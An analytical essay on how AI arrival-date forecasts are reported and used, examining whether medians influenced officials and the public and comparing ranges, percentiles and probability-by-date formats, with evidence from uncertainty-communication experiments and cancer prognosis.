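The evidence about governments is thinner. In reply to Yudkowsky, one commenter cited a 2017 Finnish foreign ministry report on existential risk, written in cooperation with the Future of Humanity Institute and another research group. The report cited a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The commenter presented this as an example of shorter timelines having practical power, but it shows only that a ministry published a date, not that Finland acted on it.

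The ministry's report warned about the survey's small sample, its selection bias and the unreliability of subjective opinions, but it gave no range around 2040. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post for policymakers, reported that Metaculus's date for AGI was August 2032 as of December 2023. It warned that the question's definition was open to dispute and that forecasters' incentives were unclear, but it omitted the 25th and 75th percentiles.

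Warnings like these give officials a useful reason to trust the year less, but they can't replace a range because they don't show how much earlier or later AGI might come. Someone preparing a budget could reasonably respond by ignoring the date or by planning for it anyway.

AI 2027 reached more senior people. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

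Vance's answer shows why an official who reads an early date may not become more cautious. Officials who believe that powerful AI is two years away and a rival is close behind may disagree about whether the government should slow down or speed up. Vance gave competition with China as his reason for doubting a pause, and mentioned neither 2027 nor any probability. *SE Gyges response* treats this as a problem for the scenario if the scenario was partly meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously.

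Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, as "frankly pissed" at having been "sold a bill of goods" after Kokotajlo said that his dates had moved later. This is Marcus's paraphrase, and he had attacked the scenario from the start, so it may make Krishnan sound angrier or more deceived than he was. Kokotajlo said, as quoted in the Irish Examiner, that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still.

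Krishnan's irritation matters because he was a leading figure in the administration's policies on frontier technologies, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The year had evidently made an impression on him, since he minded the change, but that doesn't show he recommended anything because of it. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the White House and did not give a reason.

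Marcus makes a much bigger claim, that the United States has built "our entire national policy" on the idea that AGI is imminent. He believes the White House takes its cues from podcasts that promoted AI 2027 and gave critics no airtime, and he hears the scenario's talking points in what Washington says. The idea may well have spread this way, but he names no law, budget or executive order that would have been different if the scenario had given a later year. Officials had other reasons to favour AI, including competition with China and the money companies were already investing.

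He also treats the later median as if it ruled out earlier dates. He writes that AGI is not coming in President Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now agrees it probably won't come this decade. But Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 28% chance of TED-AI before that term ends in January 2029, and implied roughly 40% by the end of 2029. On that forecast, a government preparing for TED-AI during the term would have been planning for a realistic possibility.

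The table sets these cases beside the two from Open Philanthropy.

| Who used the date | Date | What accompanied it | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Over 10% by 2036 | No median | He said AI would otherwise have had lower priority |
| Open Philanthropy staff, as Yudkowsky recalls | About 30 years away | Cotra's full report was public | A reason for judging MIRI's applications, but no grant named |
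| Finnish foreign ministry, 2017 | 50% by 2040 | Warnings about the survey, no range | None given |
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | August 2032 | Warnings about definition and incentives, no range | None given |
| Vance | None mentioned | He had read AI 2027 | He gave China as his reason for doubting a pause |
| Krishnan, according to Marcus | 2027 | Later medians were public | None given |

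Of the decision-makers covered here, only Karnofsky said how a different forecast would have changed his decision, and he was not using a median. There seems to be no public example of a government changing a policy or budget because a median date moved.

### Does an earlier date make the public want action?

Dates could also influence governments indirectly, through voters. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* assumes this influence when it argues that, if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation and may come to share the public's expectations.

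The closest thing to a test is Menon and Zhang's experiment with the dates 2026, 2030 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), all of its 2,440 participants except a control group read about job losses from "transformative AI". Here the term had yet another meaning, AI that could replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses.

The earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job losses or support for any of the policies in the survey, which included a universal basic income and limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for any of the policies.

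So hearing that experts expected AI to take jobs had some effect, but the particular year made little difference. The researchers had drawn on construal level theory in psychology, which suggests that a threat should feel more pressing when it is nearer in time. But according to UC Merced, the only date that significantly increased worry on its own was 2060, the most distant one.

The experiment can't rule out small effects. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and will often miss smaller ones. Comparing all three forecast groups with the control group gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13, which may partly explain why an effect on worry appeared there. But the experiment would probably have detected a large change in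 attitudes from moving the date by thirty years.

Another reason not to treat the result as a refutation of the argument about legislation is that the argument is about people's beliefs, which the experiment hardly changed. A short text naming the year 2026 didn't convince many people, but someone who became convinced that AGI was two years away might well want new laws.

All three texts in the experiment gave a single year rather than a range, so the results also don't show whether "a one in ten chance by 2030" would have been more believable, or more worrying, than "2030". The fieldwork was in March 2024, before most of the advances that led forecasters to shorten their timelines, and people might find an early date easier to believe now. There seems to be no similar experiment with legislators or civil servants, who might respond differently from the public.

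## What should be reported beside a median, or instead of it?

Menon and Zhang gave their participants a single year, as most people do when they repeat an AI forecast. Toby Ord thinks a single year is the wrong kind of answer. In an interview recorded in July, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said the best short summary of when AI will transform the world is "We don't know".

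### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates that informed forecasters find credible, instead of deciding whether AI will come soon or late. Well-informed people disagree by decades. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of the others understand the question better. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each has about an even chance of being the one who understands it better.

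A forecaster with a much better record than others could reasonably give their forecasts less weight. But in the AI Digest survey, forecasters who were more accurate in the short term didn't tend to give either earlier or later dates.

Individual forecasts also span a wide range of dates. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He compares three forecasts from 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves overlapped a good deal.

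Ord is also concerned that when a forecaster says "four years" and means a median, almost everyone will understand something like three to five years. He writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He gives no survey evidence for this, though the newspaper articles about AI 2027 fit his description.

Ord uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast to show why a plan based on the median fails. In that forecast, AI that matches top experts had a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance during the next term, which contains the median, and a 37% chance later. A government that prepared only for the next term would therefore have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

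Kokotajlo now expects this AI sooner, but the argument doesn't depend on his old figures. His November forecast with Lifland and others still gives at least a 35% chance that the AI arrives in 2028 or later.

Ord worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

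### Why most people might still work on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would have more effect if AI came soon. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, and the danger would probably be greater. Safeguards are also easier to design for a world that still looks like today's. He expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came later, and work aimed at later dates to be less useful if AI came early.

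Greenblatt's own forecast was wide. He gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

He and Ord could accept the same distribution and still disagree about what to do. As in the earlier example of a funder's grant, the choice depends on *k*, the good the work does if AI arrives early divided by the good it does if AI arrives late. With Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term and 72% for everything later, early and late arrival contribute equally to the work's expected value when *k* is about 2.6 (0.72 ÷ 0.28). Above that, most of the value comes from early arrival, even though late arrival is much more likely. If they agree on the distribution, their disagreement is about *k*, and a better forecast would not settle it.

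*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the think tank Forethought, suggests that *k* varies with the kind of work. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by at least that much more in that case.

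Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, the note favours dates more than ten years away. Greenblatt had said that the counterargument he found most sympathetic was based on this kind of work, though he didn't accept it. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its percentages depend on judgements about things like Chinese influence over the future.

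One reader also doubted Greenblatt's claim that work aimed at early dates does little harm if AI comes late. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies justify building more powerful AI on the grounds that it is coming soon anyway.

Ord accepts that preparing for AI to arrive early has special advantages, and he thinks governments do too little of it. He objects to the advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. In the interview with Wiblin, he estimated that the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. That matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He would like people to specialise in different periods, so that somebody is preparing for each.

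### Do medians exaggerate disagreement?

A friend of Cotra's, defending her report online, argued that forecasters seem to disagree more if you compare their medians than if you compare their probabilities for a particular date. The forecasts below, all for transformative AI or something close to it, partly support this.

| Forecaster | Median | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 2060 | Over 10% |
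| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 15% |
| Lifland, July 2022 | About 2050 | About 20% |
| Cotra, August 2022 | 2040 | 35% |

Karnofsky's median was ten years later than Cotra's first one, but their probabilities of arrival by 2036 differed by less than five percentage points. Anyone deciding what to do before 2036 could have treated the two forecasts as nearly the same.

When a forecast rises slowly, a small difference in probability moves the median a long way. Suppose one person gives AI a 2% chance of arriving each year from 2026 and another gives it 3%. Their medians are 2060 and 2049, eleven years apart, but their chances of arrival by 2036 are 18% and 26%.

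The gap between medians doesn't always exaggerate the difference between forecasts, though. The medians in Cotra's two forecasts are also ten years apart, and the probability she gave to arrival by 2036 more than doubled between them. Lifland's July 2022 median matched Cotra's first, but he thought arrival by 2036 somewhat more likely than she had. A ten-year gap between medians can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all to someone planning for 2036.

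Cotra's friend guessed that people who expected AI sooner than Cotra did in 2020 might have given it a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, while Cotra gave it 15%. If AI arrives by then, that will favour their forecast over hers by a factor of 2.7 (0.40 ÷ 0.15). If it doesn't, that will favour hers by a factor of 1.4 (0.85 ÷ 0.60). Neither result would show that one side had been foolish, but the two probabilities are far enough apart to justify different budgets.

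Another post on timelines makes a similar distinction. Its author thinks that a median of six years rather than fifteen makes little difference to strategy, but that raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could make a substantial one. A reader replied that a median of a hundred years rather than ten would matter too.

### A safeguard that takes five years to build

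Suppose a government can build a safeguard against dangerous AI in five years. A cruder stopgap takes one year and gives 75% as much protection. Two advisers put the median arrival of dangerous AI eight years away. The first is fairly sure of the date and sees only a 5% chance of arrival within five years, and none within one. The second thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year, at about 8%. The table shows the expected protection when dangerous AI arrives, as a share of what the finished safeguard would give.

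| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 years | 8 years |
| Chance that the safeguard is ready in time | 95% | 65% |
| Expected protection from the safeguard alone | 95% | 65% |
| Expected protection from the stopgap alone | 75% | 69% |
| Expected protection from both, started now | 99% | 85% |

The government cannot tell from the median alone which project to choose or how much it would gain by building both. If it can afford only one, it should build the full safeguard under the first forecast and the stopgap under the second. If it can afford both, adding the stopgap to the safeguard gains four percentage points under the first forecast and twenty under the second.

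It could also do harm if an official treated the eight-year median as a deadline and concluded that a five-year safeguard project could wait three years. The safeguard would then be finished at the median date, so its chance of being ready in time would fall to 50% under either forecast.

The most useful figure for this government is the chance of arrival within five years. A different project would need the chance of arrival by a different date, so a forecaster who doesn't know what readers are planning has to report probabilities for more than one date.

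### Other ways to report the same forecast

The table applies several formats to Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026. The 25th and 75th percentiles are estimates from the figures for presidential terms.

| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | December 2030 | The date with even odds | The chance of much earlier or later dates |
| Three percentiles (10th, 50th, 90th) | 2027, 2030, after 2050 | The width of the range, and that it is lopsided | How probability is spread between those dates |
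| Five percentiles (adding the 25th and 75th) | 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036, after 2050 | Also where the middle half lies | Brevity |
| Probability by a date | 28% before January 2029 | The risk that a plan is too late | Everything after that date |
| Interval in words | "It could well come before 2029 and will probably come before 2037" | The main message, in a form people can repeat | The size of each probability |
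| Full curve | A graph | Every percentile | Anything a listener can repeat |
| Conditional forecast | None (the group hadn't settled its assumptions) | What the date depends on | The chance that the condition fails |

Percentiles are useful only if the forecaster says which ones they are. Metaculus's range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For Kokotajlo's forecast, that range would be 2028 to 2036, which leaves out half of the probability.

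A curve contains the most information, but its shape can mislead. Kokotajlo's graph shows the probability of arrival in each year, and Ord observes that its only obvious feature is the peak, even though Kokotajlo thought arrival by that date was unlikely. A cumulative curve has no such peak, and readers can use it to find the probability of arrival by any date.

Readers of a conditional forecast also need the probability that its condition will be met. Allowing for the chance that the condition fails moved LEAP's median from 2050 to about 2057. Likewise, if a date assumes that nobody slows AI down, readers need to know how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is.

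Forecasters using any of these formats can also say whether their numbers take other experts' views into account, as Greenblatt did in his comment. He said that his probabilities were close to his own view before deferring to other experts, and that deferring would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later. He reports his view before deferring so that people don't pass one another's opinions around as new evidence. An official who wants the best available estimate may prefer the view after deferring.

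### What happens when people see a range

Experts often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then answered questions on seven-point scales.

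| Average score | Estimate only | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Trust in the number | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, with no clear loss of trust. The vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and the writers. Pooling four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. In a live BBC News article about unemployment, a range made the figure seem slightly less certain and had no detectable effect on trust.

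The results are less encouraging about whether people understand the uncertainty. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make a number seem uncertain. People may notice that a forecast has a range without taking in its width, which is what Ord most wants them to notice.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty again lowered trust more than a range did.

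Their second study is more relevant to forecasting, because half of its 2,309 British participants read a prediction of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Some of them also saw a range of 371 to 1,081, which, as with AI dates, was much wider on the high side. The range didn't reduce trust, but people who saw it rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. Participants may already have assumed that any prediction is uncertain, or may have ignored the range.

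Other evidence is less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving future COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered general trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in some earlier studies 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. None of these experiments gave people a range spanning decades or asked them to make a plan using one.

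### How doctors report a lopsided forecast

Cancer doctors have a similar problem when patients ask how long they will live. Survival times have a long right tail, so *Disarming the guarded prognosis* recommends ranges that extend further above the median than below it and calls an answer such as "6 months" misleading.

*Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that turns a doctor's estimate of median survival into three scenarios. If the median is 12 months, about 10% of patients should fall in the worst case of under 3 months, half in the most likely case of 6 to 24 months, and 10% in the best case of 36 months or more.

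Thirty-three doctors used the tool with 222 patients. The ranges were fairly accurate. 7% of patients died within the worst case, 51% died within the most likely case and 13% survived into the best case. Only 27% of the doctors' single estimates came within a third of the actual survival time. Of the patients who answered a questionnaire, 91% found the scenarios helpful, although 41% found them upsetting.

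The trial had no comparison group, and its patients wanted numbers and had a doctor to explain them. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 88% of 505 people with experience of cancer preferred three scenarios and 5% preferred a single median. People may not best understand the format they prefer.

The doctors' rule fits the middle of Kokotajlo's forecast well but not its late tail. In early 2026, his median was just under five years away. Half and double that time give mid-2028 and late 2035, each within about a year of his actual 25th and 75th percentiles. The best-case rule, three times the median, gives about 2040, but his 90th percentile was after 2050. A forecaster who used this format would have to state the late tail separately.

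### When a range sounds like no answer

One reader of Ord's essay found it very helpful but couldn't see how to apply it when talking to friends. He had been telling people that he didn't know, but that AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, and he thought most of them found this "pathetically vague and unhelpful". Another reader suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American colleges do with the test scores of the students they admit. The first replied that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew.

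The experiments don't resolve this objection, because they measured trust and perceived uncertainty, and a listener can trust a range but still find it useless. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That is easy to remember, but "can't rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance, which call for very different preparations.

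Adding a probability to each date solves this without making the sentence much longer. In early 2026, Kokotajlo could have said that AI as good as top experts at almost everything had about a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 60% chance before 2033, but might still not exist in 2050.
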